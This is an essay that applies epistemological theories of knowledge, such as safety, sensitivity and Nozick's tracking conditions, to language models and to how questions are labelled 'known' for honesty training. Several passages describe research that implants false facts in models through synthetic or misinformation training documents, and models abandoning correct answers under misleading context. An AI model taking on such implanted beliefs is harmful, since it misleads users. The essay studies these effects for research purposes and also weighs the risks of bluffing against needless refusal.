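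The labels depend heavily on the number of tests. If each of the 30 or so queries had an independent 5 percent chance of a reversal, only about one recommendation in five would pass them all. Even when a recommendation passes, the model might have reversed it in a context that nobody tried.

A more basic difference from safety is that the measure records whether a preference stays the same, not whether it is true. A model with a fixed bias could therefore get strong warrant on every question the bias affects. But a reversal in a narrower context may be correct. If a tablet suits most college students but a laptop suits engineering students, a model that answered accordingly would get only conditional warrant. The test also forced a choice between two options, so the model could not abstain. A version for factual questions would need reference answers and would count errors instead of reversals.

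### Apparent knowledge without safety

Some philosophers deny that knowledge has to be safe. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine that you pour a glass of clean water while standing beside someone who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have slipped a tasteless toxin into your glass, and you would still have believed that the water was pure. She nearly lost, so your belief could easily have been false. Still, nothing is wrong with the water or with your reasons, and you seem to know that the water is pure.

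In an example from Juan Comesaña, Andy is having a Halloween party at his house, and Judy stands at a crossroads telling every guest that the party is down the left-hand road. Andy doesn't want Michael to find the party, so if Judy sees Michael, she will give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right-hand road. You nearly come dressed as Michael but change your mind. Judy directs you to the left, and you seem to know where the party is, although you could easily have believed the same thing on the same basis and been wrong.

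Bogardus replies that in both examples the danger has passed by the time you form the belief. Someone who finds a gas mask just before poison fills the room was in danger but is now safe. Likewise, once you arrive at the crossroads without the costume, Judy's directions will not mislead you. This reply holds recent history fixed, which is hard to reconcile with the showroom example, where a belief was unsafe just because an owner could have chosen differently that morning.

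Bogardus nevertheless rejects safety because of a different case, in which the danger is still present. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. Someone has left a radioactive isotope nearby, which will decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. By chance it has not yet decayed when Smith walks in at 8:22 and reads the correct time. Smith seems to know the time, because the clock is working perfectly, but could very easily have arrived a minute later and read a frozen clock.

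One way to defend safety is to count more of the surroundings as part of the method used to form a belief. Williamson treats drinking clean water and drinking poisoned water as different bases for belief, so the poisoned glass is irrelevant to whether a belief formed after drinking clean water is safe. Grundmann also allows the method to include outside conditions, but requires a good reason for what is held fixed. Otherwise, beliefs based on a clock that works for one minute a day would count as safe during that minute. The requirement is sensible, because a method that includes whatever made the belief true could never produce a false belief.

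Sosa changed his mind after considering a case of his own, in which a prankster controls both the colour of a surface and the light that falls on it. You see a red surface in white light, but the prankster might as easily have shown you a white surface in red light. Sosa thinks you plausibly know the surface is red. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, interprets him as having given up safety as a condition on knowledge, and compares the prankster to figures in debates about free will who would have interfered with a person's decision but never needed to. On this view, knowledge depends on the actual exercise of a competence. Safety is still part of what makes an ability a competence, since a competence must not easily lead to false beliefs in normal conditions, but Sosa may have to use the idea of knowledge to say which conditions are normal.

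Similarly, suppose a company answers questions with a large language model but switches to a small one when its servers are busy. A user asks about the Boardwalk a second before the switch, and the large model correctly names Oasis. The small one would have named The Stone Roses. The switch makes the user's belief unsafe if the method is "asking this company's service", but not if it is "using the large model". Anyone who thinks that you know the water is pure should probably also say that the user can learn the answer from the large model, even this close to the switch.

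### Safe belief without knowledge

The opposite objection is that a belief can be safe without being knowledge. Pritchard imagines a man called Temp who records the temperature of a room by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its readings go up and down at random. But whenever Temp takes a reading, a hidden helper heats or cools the room to match. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because his readings should depend on the room's temperature and don't.

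A defender of safety can reply that a human helper could easily make a mistake, so the beliefs are not safe. Replacing the helper with a machine that adjusts the room's temperature instantly and never fails would answer this reply. But the broken thermometer would then control the heating, so it would be less obvious that someone who reads it doesn't know the temperature.

Pritchard accepts that safety is not enough for knowledge and also requires that the true belief come from the believer's ability. Pritchard uses the term "modest" anti-luck epistemology for the view that avoiding luck is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. Grundmann defends the "robust" view that a true belief free of this kind of luck is knowledge.

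A model could be in Temp's position if people acted on what it wrote. For example, a model with no information about a band's plans might predict the first song of each concert, while a member of the band secretly reads the predictions and makes sure they come true. A tester would find no errors in any resample, in any wording or for any concert on the tour, even though the model had no way to find out what the band would play.

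## Sensitivity, or whether the answer would differ if the fact did

In the concert example, the band chooses its songs to match the model's predictions, so the predictions do not depend on the songs in the way they should. If the band had ignored a prediction one night and opened with something else, the model would still have made the same prediction. The sensitivity condition is meant to exclude beliefs like this by requiring that a person who knows something would not believe it by the same method if it were false.

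To apply this to the Boardwalk, a tester has to ask what the model would say if Oasis had played its first concert elsewhere. Repeating the question cannot show this, because the history of Oasis stays the same each time.

### Nozick's four conditions

The best-known theory of this kind is Robert Nozick's. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged text from a 1981 book, proposes four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a person *S* to know a proposition *p*:

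1. The proposition is true.
2. *S* believes it.
3. If it were false, *S* would not believe it.
4. In other, similar situations where it is true, *S* would still believe it.

A belief that meets conditions 3 and 4 "tracks" the truth. Both conditions concern only situations close to the actual one, so a person can know something despite being wrong about it in some remote situation. *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* explains that Nozick called condition 3 "variation" and condition 4 "adherence", and used "sensitivity" for the two together. Philosophers now use "sensitivity" for condition 3 alone.

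Condition 3 excludes many lucky beliefs. Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket, so he would still have believed that the man who would get the job had ten coins even if Smith himself had nine. Someone who expects to lose a lottery because of the odds would be just as sure of losing if they held the winning ticket.

Nozick adds condition 4, even though *p* is true and *S* already believes it, because *S* could still fail to know *p*. In his example, scientists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank, making him believe that he is in a tank. His belief is true, and he would not hold it outside the tank. But the scientists could just as well have made him believe the opposite, so he doesn't know that he is in a tank.

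In another case, from Gilbert Harman, newspapers correctly report a dictator's death and then all falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead. Nozick concludes that this person does not know it, because reading the denials would have changed their mind. By the same standard, a model that abandons the answer "Oasis" when a user falsely denies it may not know the answer, no matter how often it names Oasis in fresh conversations.

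The conditions also need to mention how the person formed the belief. Suppose a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would believe it anyway. She fails condition 3, yet she clearly knows he is well. Barrington, in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, gives Nozick's revised conditions, which hold the method *M* fixed:

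- Condition 3: if *p* were false and *S* used *M* to settle whether *p*, *S* would not believe *p* by *M*.
- Condition 4: if *p* were true and *S* used *M* to settle whether *p*, *S* would believe *p* by *M*.

If the grandmother looked at her grandson when he was ill, she would see that he was ill. Her belief therefore passes.

### Why more resamples do not test sensitivity

Resampling changes the random draws but not the fact, so it can provide evidence about adherence. If the model names Oasis in seven of ten resamples, it fails to give the true answer in three situations that differ from the others only by chance. Other wordings and longer conversations test adherence in situations less like the original.

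Abstentions count differently for adherence than for safety. A model that names Oasis four times and abstains six times makes no errors, but often fails to give the true answer in very similar situations. This counts against adherence on Nozick's first wording. It is less clear whether it does on the revised wording, because a model that abstains has arguably not settled the question by any method.

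Sensitivity requires a different probability. Let *a* be the probability that the model names Oasis given that Oasis played, and *b* the probability that it would name Oasis if another band had played instead. Sampled accuracy estimates *a*, while sensitivity requires *b* to be close to zero. Two imaginary models can agree on the first and differ on the second:

| Model | a | b | Expected correct answers in 10 resamples | In 10,000 |
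|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the answer from accurate records | 0.7 | 0 | 7 | 7,000 |
| Associates any Manchester club with Oasis | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7 | 7,000 |

The two models produce answers with the same probabilities, so no number of resamples can tell them apart.

A correct answer can still be indirect evidence of sensitivity. If a model gives the right eight-digit catalogue number for a museum object, it almost certainly did not guess, and a record of the number probably reached it in training. But this evidence comes from how hard the number is to guess, so a thousand repetitions add little to the first answer. The answer also doesn't show that the record would have been different if the object had a different number.

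### If another band had played

Writers described the Boardwalk concert after it happened. If another band had made its debut there, their articles would probably have named that band, and a model trained on them would probably have learned that name. If so, the model's answer is sensitive to the fact through those articles, even though the model's parameters no longer change.

If Oasis had first played elsewhere, the music writer who confused two clubs would still have named the Boardwalk, and the model would have learned the mistake. The model's answer is therefore not sensitive to the fact, even if the model scores as well as one trained on good sources.

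A model's answer might count as sensitive to a fact because, if the fact had been different, the articles it was trained on would have been different, and so would its answer. This assumes that a network trained on those other articles would still be the same model. The same assumption is easy to accept for a person, who would still be the same person after reading a different newspaper. But if a model is identical with its parameters, the other network is a different model, and its answer is irrelevant to whether this model's answer is sensitive to the fact.

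How the method is defined matters just as much. Barrington says that "watching the grandson run around energetically" is too narrow a method for the grandmother. Holding it fixed means imagining that the boy is ill and still runs around energetically, so she could never detect the illness. Similarly, if a model's method is "running these parameters on this prompt", its answers have the same probabilities whatever happened at the Boardwalk, and none of its beliefs about the outside world can be sensitive. A wider method, such as "learning from published texts and then answering", allows the answer to vary with the fact. According to Barrington, Nozick gives no rule for choosing between narrow and wide methods.

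Facts that change after training are harder for a model to track. Suppose a model finished training in March, and in December a tester asks it who the mayor of a town is. The mayor narrowly won re-election in November, and the model correctly names her in all ten resamples. If she had lost, the model would have named her just as often. Its belief that she is mayor now is therefore insensitive, although its belief that she was mayor in March may be sensitive.

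### Changing the text a model learns from

Researchers can't change who played at the Boardwalk, but they can change the documents about it in a model's training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method for adding or removing pretraining documents relevant to a particular fact, which are found by checking whether certain terms occur together or by using a search system. Adding relevant documents consistently promoted learning of the facts but did not guarantee it, and removing them suppressed learning but did not always prevent it.

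If a model still names Oasis after researchers remove the articles about the band's first concert, the researchers may have missed some, or the model may be answering from the link between Oasis and Manchester. Removal also tests a different situation from the one in Nozick's condition. It shows what the model would say without the record, but if *p* were false, there would normally be a record of something else.

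*Layer of Truth* (2025) comes closer by putting competing claims into the training text. It pairs each true statement with a plausible false alternative, then trains a pretrained model further on texts that express one or the other in varied contexts. The share of false texts, ρ, takes values such as 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. For each value, the researchers measure whether the model prefers the true or the false continuation of the same prompt, and they define its belief as that preference.

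This directly tests how stored information responds to a changed record. It differs from sampled accuracy, because a model can prefer Oasis to the one alternative it is given and still name a third band when answering freely. The model was also trained on ordinary text before the false claims, so its training history differs from the one it would have had if those claims had been true.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) trains models on synthetic documents written to implant a false fact. The strength of the belief depended most on whether the documents agreed with one another and directly reinforced the fact. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made little difference, though replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggested that models may learn to trust reliable-looking documents more,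 so the finding about credibility may not hold in every setting.

If it holds widely, a model's sensitivity depends heavily on its training texts being right, because the model does little to separate good sources from bad ones. A correction in one careful history might have little effect against many consistent copies of the music writer's mistake. A model with an implanted belief also resembles the person in the tank. Researchers could implant the true claim about the Boardwalk, but they could have implanted a false one the same way, so the model's correct answers would depend on their choice.

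If a model had learned a different fact, more than its answer would change. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models train on misinformation collected from Facebook and then on truthful corrections. Comparison models train first on matched truthful material and then on the same corrections. Comparing the models' factual answers, decisions and general test scores can show when a model returns to the right answer without recovering its ability to make good decisions on the topic. The question-and-answer format used for sampled accuracy would miss that difference.

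### Changing the fact or the document

All these experiments test whether a model's answer changes when its training text does. Sensitivity also requires that the text would change if the fact did. Suppose the published record has a 95 percent chance of changing when the fact does, and a model trained on the changed record has an 80 percent chance of dropping its old answer. If the model keeps the old answer whenever the record stays the same, it would drop that answer about 76 percent of the time when the fact changes (0.95 × 0.8). Experiments that rewrite the training text measure only the second probability, the 80 percent.

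Comparing model versions from before and after a real change can test the whole chain from fact to answer. Suppose 100 offices changed hands between two versions' training dates, and the older version correctly names the earlier holder of 80. If the newer version still gives the earlier holder as the current one for 20 of those 80, its answer failed to change with the fact in a quarter of cases. An abstention would pass, because condition 3 requires only that the model stop believing the old answer. A matched set of offices that did not change hands would show how often answers change for other reasons, such as a different training method.

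Changing a document in the prompt is a test that takes far fewer resources. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives each question seven alternative documents of equal length in tokens. For the capital of France, one document correctly names Paris, two make a false statement, such as naming Lima, two give a fact about another country, and two are unrelated, such as a sentence about a library's opening hours.

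If the model switches to Lima, its answer depends on the document. If it stays with Paris, the answer probably comes from its stored association. Neither response is always better, because a model that resists every surprising document has stronger adherence when the document is false but can't correct its answer when a capital really moves.

Asking the model what it read is an unreliable way to find out which source it used. In one condition of *Context or Knowledge*, the researchers removed the internal record of the document after the model had answered. When Qwen3-32B was then asked to repeat the document, it reconstructed it from its own answer 26.2 percent of the time.

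| Test | What changes | Does it test stored knowledge? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Random draws | Yes, but only adherence | The fact never changes |
| Removing training documents | The record | Yes | Other texts or cues may supply the answer |
| Training on false documents | The record | Yes | It shows a response to text, whether or not the text follows the facts |
| Comparing model versions | The fact and usually the record | Yes, across versions | Other differences between the versions may affect the answer |
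| Replacing a document in the prompt | The current evidence | No, mainly the use of context | The model may follow false documents as readily as true ones |

### Inherited and live answerability

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) distinguishes between what a model inherits from training and what it can still respond to. An output is "answerable" to a fact to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system, or "arrangement", includes the model and any records, tools, sensors or human reviewers active for the task.

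Derivative answerability comes from corrections that people made before or during training. If historians checked the Boardwalk story against posters and fixed mistakes, and the effects of those corrections survived training, the model's answers benefit from some of that checking. Reynolds uses propaganda to show that copying alone is not enough, since it can leave lasting patterns in a model even though its writers corrected it to please an audience or follow a party line. A chain of articles that all repeat one music writer wouldn't provide derivative answerability either if nobody in the chain checked the facts.

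A model's answer has live answerability only if a new mismatch between the answer and the fact can still affect the output. Once training ends, a new election result can't reach the model through its old texts, but it can through a search tool. Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If a calibrated instrument produces it, an error can show up in the instrument's logs and checks. If a text-only model produces it because such figures are common in laboratory reports, the amount of lead in this sample has no effect on the answer.

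Giving a model a tool does not guarantee that its answer will change when the fact does. A search system with an old index may return last year's mayor, or the model may ignore a correct result. If a user corrects the model in a chat that leaves no lasting record, it will make the same mistake in the next conversation because its parameters haven't changed.

Reynolds also discusses self-consistency, a technique that samples several answers and favours the one on which most agree. This strengthens agreement within the model, but checking the answer against the facts requires a source outside the sampling process. Training against a reliable checker can correct the model's errors while training lasts. The model keeps the improvement afterwards, but learning arithmetic this way doesn't enable it to check whether a figure published today is right.

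Reynolds uses "truth-tracking" to mean patterned support that makes correct outputs more likely to survive checks and changes of circumstance, and explicitly distinguishes this from Nozick's theory. Answerability comes in degrees and belongs to a whole arrangement, while Nozick's conditions apply to one person's belief in one proposition. A model could therefore have strong derivative answerability about music history in general but still have an insensitive belief about the Boardwalk.

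The framework makes testable predictions. Adding search should mostly help with medical questions that guidelines can answer, while adding a measuring tool should help with questions about a particular patient's current condition. If search alone helped equally with both, that would count against the distinction. Another proposed test compares a frozen record with live access to the same source, both when the source changes and when it does not. These tests are still proposals, so the framework is better supported as a way to classify systems than to predict their errors.

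### Knowing a fact without knowing what follows from it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge. The main reason is that it conflicts with closure, the principle that if you know *p*, and believe *q* because *p* implies it, you also know *q*.

Suppose a model has good sources and believes that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. That claim implies a second one, that Oasis did not first play elsewhere and then have every record falsified to list the Boardwalk. If Oasis had first played elsewhere, honest records would list that venue, and the model would not make the same claim. If the records had also been falsified, the model would still believe them. On Nozick's theory, the model can therefore know the first claim but not the second.

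Nozick accepts this kind of result because it explains how we can have ordinary knowledge despite sceptical arguments. He says he can know that he is sitting in Jerusalem without knowing that he is not floating in a tank near Alpha Centauri, being fed that experience. Keith DeRose calls such statements "abominable conjunctions". Few people would be comfortable saying, for example, "I know I have hands, but I don't know that I'm not a handless victim of a demon."

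Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, replies that such statements sound less strange when they are about someone else. Suppose a couple read a train timetable, and one confirms that it has not changed while the other buys coffee. It seems fine to say that the one buying coffee knows when the train leaves but does not know that the timetable is unchanged. A researcher who had checked the records could say something similar about the model.

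That makes the conflict with closure easier to accept, but Nozick's theory also has an internal problem. Let *H* be "I have hands" and *N* be "I am not a handless brain in a vat". Nozick allows a person who knows *H* to infer "*H* or *N*", and a person who knows any claim to infer a logically equivalent one. But *H* implies *N*, so "*H* or *N*" is equivalent to *N*. A person who knows *H* could therefore use these two rules to come to know *N*, which Nozick says nobody knows. Alspector-Kelly concludes that the theory as written is inconsistent, and avoiding this means giving up one of the two rules, both of which are very plausible.

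*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* tries to keep both closure and sensitivity by applying the sensitivity test to a person's reasons. It counts a true belief as knowledge if the person would not have those reasons were the belief false. In one example, Jimmy sees a zebra at a zoo with no lookalikes and infers that it is not a zonkey, a cross between a zebra and a donkey. He could not tell the two apart by sight, but his reason for believing that the animal is not a zonkey is the fact that it is a zebra. He would not have that reason if it were a zonkey, so he knows both that it is a zebra and that it is not a zonkey.

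This preserves closure, although it may give Jimmy too much credit for ruling out an animal he couldn't recognise. The theory says he lacks a further kind of knowledge, which is knowing that the animal is a zebra rather than a zonkey. The theory is also hard to apply to a model that answers without reasoning. The model's reason for its answer might be the state that training left in its parameters, and a tester would then have to ask whether that state would exist if the fact were different.

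### Induction and the place of the method

Sensitivity also seems to rule out some knowledge based on past experience. In a case from Ernest Sosa, Ernie drops a bag down a rubbish chute that has never failed and soon believes the bag is in the basement. He seems to know this, but he would have believed it even if the bag had caught on something.

A model relies on similar reasoning whenever it answers a question about the present from old training data. If France had moved its capital last week, a model without live access would still say Paris. Someone who had spent the week camping would say the same. People would normally say that the camper knows the capital of France, so an argument that frozen models know nothing about the present would rule out much human knowledge too.

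A defender of sensitivity can reply that the closest possibility in which Paris is not the capital may be one where it lost that status long ago. The training texts would then be different, and so would the model's answer. For the mayor, the closest possibility is that the November election went differently, so the model's answer would stay the same. Sensitivity then has the sensible implication that the model can know which city is the capital but not who the mayor is.

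But considering only the closest possibility does not always give a sensible result. Barrington imagines that someone orders a nuclear strike, confirms that it has destroyed a country, and concludes that a friend who was there is dead. The friend could have survived through an absurd combination of actions that nobody knows about. Those actions would be a far smaller change than cancelling the strike, so in the closest possibility where the friend is alive, the strike still happens and the person still believes the friend is dead. The belief is therefore insensitive, although it seems to be knowledge.

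Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, argues that holding the method fixed can't solve both the problem of induction and the problem of luck. There are two places to put the method:

- **In the "if" part:** consider the closest situation where *p* is false and *S* uses the same method. Ernie has dropped the bag and it is stuck, so he is wrong. His inductive belief is insensitive.
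- **In the "then" part:** consider the closest situation where *p* is false, whatever method *S* uses there. The chute may be closed for maintenance, so Ernie never drops the bag or forms the belief. His actual belief is sensitive.

The second version counts some lucky beliefs as sensitive. Suppose the grandmother's eyesight is so poor that a sick boy looks healthy to her. If her grandson were ill, she would believe her family's lies instead of looking at him, so she would not form the false belief by sight. Her actual belief therefore counts as sensitive, even though she can barely tell a sick child from a healthy one.

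The two versions also disagree about the stranger in the telephone directory. A model infers that this person never won a Nobel Prize from the fact that such prizes are rare. If the stranger had won one, the training text would probably have mentioned it, and the model would have recalled the prize instead of relying on the odds. The second version therefore counts the model's belief as sensitive. The first version counts it as insensitive, because it assumes the model would still rely on the odds and so would still say "no".

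Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush defend sensitivity by denying that Ernie knows where the bag is. They say he knows only that it is very likely in the basement. Zhao finds this implausible because people say they know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will. Becker and Roush's reply is more attractive for a model asked about a recent election, since its old texts support only "probably the same mayor".

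### Truths that could not have been otherwise

On standard accounts, any "if" statement with an impossible condition is automatically true. Truths of arithmetic could not have been false, so every belief in one would meet condition 3 and count as sensitive, however the person formed it, including the coin-tosser's belief that 42 × 17 = 714. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* uses a different logic, in which an impossible condition does not imply everything, so sensitivity can still rule out beliefs held for bad reasons.

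Without such a change, only adherence can rule out a lucky true belief. The coin-tosser fails this condition because the coin could easily have landed the other way, and then the coin-tosser wouldn't have believed the true equation. Resampling can detect this kind of luck in a model, so it comes closer to testing all of Nozick's conditions for a sum than for the Boardwalk. But a device that prints "714" in response to every question would still pass.

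## Which questions each criterion marks as known for honesty training

In honesty training, researchers usually train a model to answer a question if the share of its sampled answers that are correct passes a threshold, and to decline it otherwise. Someone who thinks that knowledge requires reliability, safety or sensitivity would label some questions differently, so the model would learn to decline different questions.

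### Six questions and six sets of labels

The six questions below are imaginary, and all their figures are stipulated. Each wording has ten resamples.

- **A** asks for the capital of a large country. The model is right every time in every wording, and it learned the answer from many accurate texts.
- **B** asks for an actor's native language. The model says "French" every time in every wording and is right, but only because the surname looks French.
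- **C** asks who designed a town hall. The model is right nine times in ten when the question follows the phrasing of an encyclopedia entry, and once in ten when it does not. Its other answers are wrong.
- **D** asks when a bridge opened. In every wording, the model names the right year once and wrong years nine times.
- **E** asks who founded a small museum. In every wording, the model gives the right name four times and abstains six times. It learned the name from one careful article.
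- **F** asks how much of their brains people use. The model repeats the common misconception, 10 percent, every time.

The two thresholds apply only to the first wording, and abstentions count in the total. The every-wording rule requires at least half the answers to be right in each wording.

Reliabilism requires that the narrowest content-neutral type of process that produced the answer be right more than 70 percent of the time. Suppose the success rates are 98 percent for recalling a well-documented fact, 75 percent for guessing from a name, 90 percent for completing a memorised sentence, 10 percent for picking a plausible candidate, 97 percent for recalling a rarely mentioned fact or else abstaining (counting only the answers given), and 90 percent for repeating a widespread claim.

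The safety test allows at most 5 percent of answers, excluding abstentions, to be wrong across resamples, rewordings and other questions that the model answers by the same process. The sensitivity test requires that the model would have given its answer much less often if the fact, and with it the published record, had been different.

| Question | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | Every wording | Reliabilism | Safety | Sensitivity |
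|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always right, good sources | Known | Known | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| B: always right, from a surname | Known | Known | Known | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| C: right in one wording | Known | Known | Unknown | Known | Unknown | Known |
| D: right once in ten | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| E: right or silent | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Known | Known | Known |
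| F: always wrong | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why the labels differ

Rewording question B leaves the surname in place, so B counts as known under all three rules based on sampled accuracy. It also counts as known under reliabilism with a minimum of 70 percent, but would not at 80 percent. B fails the safety test because the same process gives wrong answers about a quarter of the time, though it would pass if the test covered only resamples and rewordings. It fails the sensitivity test because the model would still say "French" if the actor had grown up speaking Italian.

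C fails both the every-wording rule and the safety test because a user could easily have chosen another phrasing and received a wrong answer. It passes the sensitivity test because, if someone else had designed the town hall, the encyclopedia would have named that person and the model would have memorised that name instead. Nozick's full theory would probably still exclude C, since the model often fails to give the true answer in slightly different situations.

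D counts as known only under the lowest threshold. If the bridge had opened in another year, the model would still have named the actual year about once in ten tries. A sensitivity test that only required this answer to be rare in that case would therefore pass D. The test has to compare how often the model gives the answer in the two cases, and for D the rates are the same.

The criteria classify E differently because of its abstentions. Its sampled accuracy is 0.4 if they count and 1.0 if they don't, so leaving them out would make E known under every criterion. Abstentions are also hard to interpret. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports that when a model sometimes responds "I don't know" to a question, the accuracy of its other responses varies from question to question. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), training data often fails to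 separate cases where a model cannot answer from cases where it can but the prompt gives it the option to abstain. A researcher could learn more about E by resampling it with a prompt that does not mention abstaining.

F is unknown in every column because the answer is false. Reliabilism comes closest to counting F as known, because repeating widespread claims is usually a reliable process, so the model's false belief would be justified. A researcher without an answer key could easily label F as known. One of the two methods in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (2025) measures knowledge by agreement between samples, and the model's answers to F agree perfectly. The purpose of honesty training determines whether a model that believes a misconception should state it or abstain.

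### What each label teaches and costs

A question's label also affects how the model answers other questions. For example, a model trained to answer D may also learn to name a year for other bridges it has little information about. In the table, bluffing means answering without good enough grounds, and needless refusal means withholding an answer the model could have given reliably.

| Criterion | Questions the model learns to answer | Questions it learns to withhold | What the label needs | Error it invites |
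|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | A, B, C, D, E | F | Ten answers and an answer key | Bluffing, as on D |
| τ = 0.5 | A, B, C | D, E, F | Ten answers and an answer key | Bluffing on B, needless refusal on E |
| Every wording | A, B | C, D, E, F | Ten answers to each of several checked paraphrases | Needless refusal, as on E and the familiar wording of C |
| Reliabilism | A, B, C, E | D, F | The process behind the answer and its success rate elsewhere | Bluffing if the type is too narrow, needless refusal if it mixes recall with guessing |
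| Safety | A, E | B, C, D, F | Enough answers in nearby cases to show that errors are rare | Needless refusal, as on the familiar wording of C |
| Sensitivity | A, C, E | B, D, F | Evidence of what the model would say if the record were different | Bluffing on C when the wording changes |

Even the simplest of these labels takes a lot of computation on a large set of questions. Aijaz and colleagues drew about 12.7 million answers from each model for their 791,060 facts in two languages. Their experiments took about 9,950 GPU-hours in total, most of it for models that reason before answering. Labelling the whole set with one 12-billion-parameter model took about 39 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

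They cut this to about seven hours by drawing one answer to every question and sampling further only where the first answer did not suggest "unknown". When a single answer suggested that label, all eight answers confirmed it 91 to 97 percent of the time. This is partly because the facts are obscure: labelling every question unknown would have been right 71 to 88 percent of the time. A probe that read the model's internal state before it answered also separated known from unknown questions, scoring 0.89 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but they left the weak cases out of both its training and its testing.

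Researchers can partly reuse "unknown" labels from another model. When one model did not know a fact, a model from another family also did not know it 76 to 99 percent of the time. The sets of known facts overlapped much less, so the "known" labels, which teach a model to make assertions, most need fresh samples.

A label for safety needs more answers because it covers more situations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come close to such a label in *Illusions of Confidence?*. They took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 resamples and added misleading context, which lowered accuracy to 33.8 percent. In one case, the model had always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of a mathematical union in 2012, but it changed its answer when other AI agents agreed on someone else.

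Their proposed score also uses questions about related facts. If p₀ is the share of right answers to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for *m* neighbouring questions, then

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

The score takes about 108 answers per fact, 30 to the main question and ten to each neighbour, of which there were 7.84 on average. It predicted stability fairly well. In one test, other agents put pressure on the model over questions it had answered with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in earlier sampling. Accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percent on the highest-scoring 35 percent of these questions and by 23 to 29 percent on the lowest-scoring 35 percent, depending on the model.

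The score might not expose B, though, because Xu and colleagues build the neighbouring questions around the answer. A model that guessed "French" from a surname could score well by knowing a lot about the French language. Their test is also stricter than many versions of safety, because it counts the other agents' false answers as testimony.

### Combining accuracy with agreement

A single threshold treats A and D alike if τ is low enough, even though the model's answers to D are nearly all different. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, add a measure of this spread. They draw six answers to each training question at temperature 0.2, each with a different solved example in the prompt, and group the answers by meaning. If p(c) is the probability of an answer with meaning *c*, the semantic entropy is

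SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. Dong and colleagues combine it with whether any of the six answers was right. They call a model "honest" on a question if all its answers mean the same thing, which is closer to being consistent than to saying what it believes.

| State in *FAITH* | Any right answer? | Semantic entropy | Imaginary questions |
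|---|---|---|---|
| Has knowledge, honest | Yes | Zero | A, B, sometimes C |
| Has knowledge, not honest | Yes | Above zero | Sometimes C and D |
| No knowledge, honest | No | Zero | F |
| No knowledge, not honest | No | Above zero | Sometimes D |

The states assigned to C and D depend on chance. If their success rates stayed the same under these settings, C would have a 53 percent chance of six right answers and D a 53 percent chance of six wrong ones. E's state depends on whether an abstention counts as a separate meaning. A and B always get the same state, because a surname can lead to answers that are both right and consistent.

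Dong and colleagues justify the number six by assuming that a model that knows an answer gives it at least half the time. Six misses in a row would then happen less than 2 percent of the time. But if a model recalls a fact only one time in ten, as it might with D, six misses in a row are more likely than not.

They put the state into the prompt in words and fine-tune the model to give the reference answer. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce responses that earn a high reward. The reward is one point for a correct answer plus a bonus or penalty, from +2 to −2, for the state. As the formula is written, the bonus or penalty is the same for every response to a given question, so a wrong answer to F earns as much as an abstention, and the model has no direct incentive to abstain.

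At answering time, another model predicts the state, so the system doesn't need to draw six samples, and a third can correct the answer using passages from Wikipedia. On three test sets with Llama3-8B, the full system correctly answered about 74 percent of the questions counted as known, compared with 71 percent for the best earlier method. Correct answers to known questions and abstentions on unknown ones together made up about 46 percent of all responses, compared with 44 percent. Describing the state in words instead of giving the model the numbers raised the first measure by two percentage points and the second by just over one. These gains are modest for a system that runs two or three models per question, and part of them comes from using Wikipedia.

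### Checking what the model has read

In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) look for the fact in the training data instead of inferring knowledge from the model's answers. They used Pythia, a model whose pretraining data is public, and labelled a trivia question answerable if a training document contained enough information to answer it. They first searched for documents containing the answer and the question's key names, then for passages close to the question in meaning. Another language model judged whether each document or passage was sufficient, and agreed with human annotators 82.8 percent of the time.

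Reportedly, 94.7 percent of the questions that a ten-out-of-ten rule would mark as unanswerable are in fact answerable. The share of answerable questions in the whole test set is the same (10,672 out of 11,266), so the figure may reflect how widely trivia appears in the training data more than anything special about the questions Pythia gets wrong.

By this standard, A, C and E are known. B is unknown as long as no training document states the actor's native language. D is known if any training document gives the year, and F is known if any corrects the misconception. A model that answers from memory could still get D and F wrong every time, because training on a document once does not guarantee that the model can recall it. Training such a model to answer every answerable question would encourage it to bluff.

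Kusuma and colleagues avoid this by letting the model consult its training data. Their system, RETAIN, retrieves the ten passages closest to a question, and a classifier checks whether any of them is sufficient to answer it. If none is, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, it answers using the first sufficient passage.

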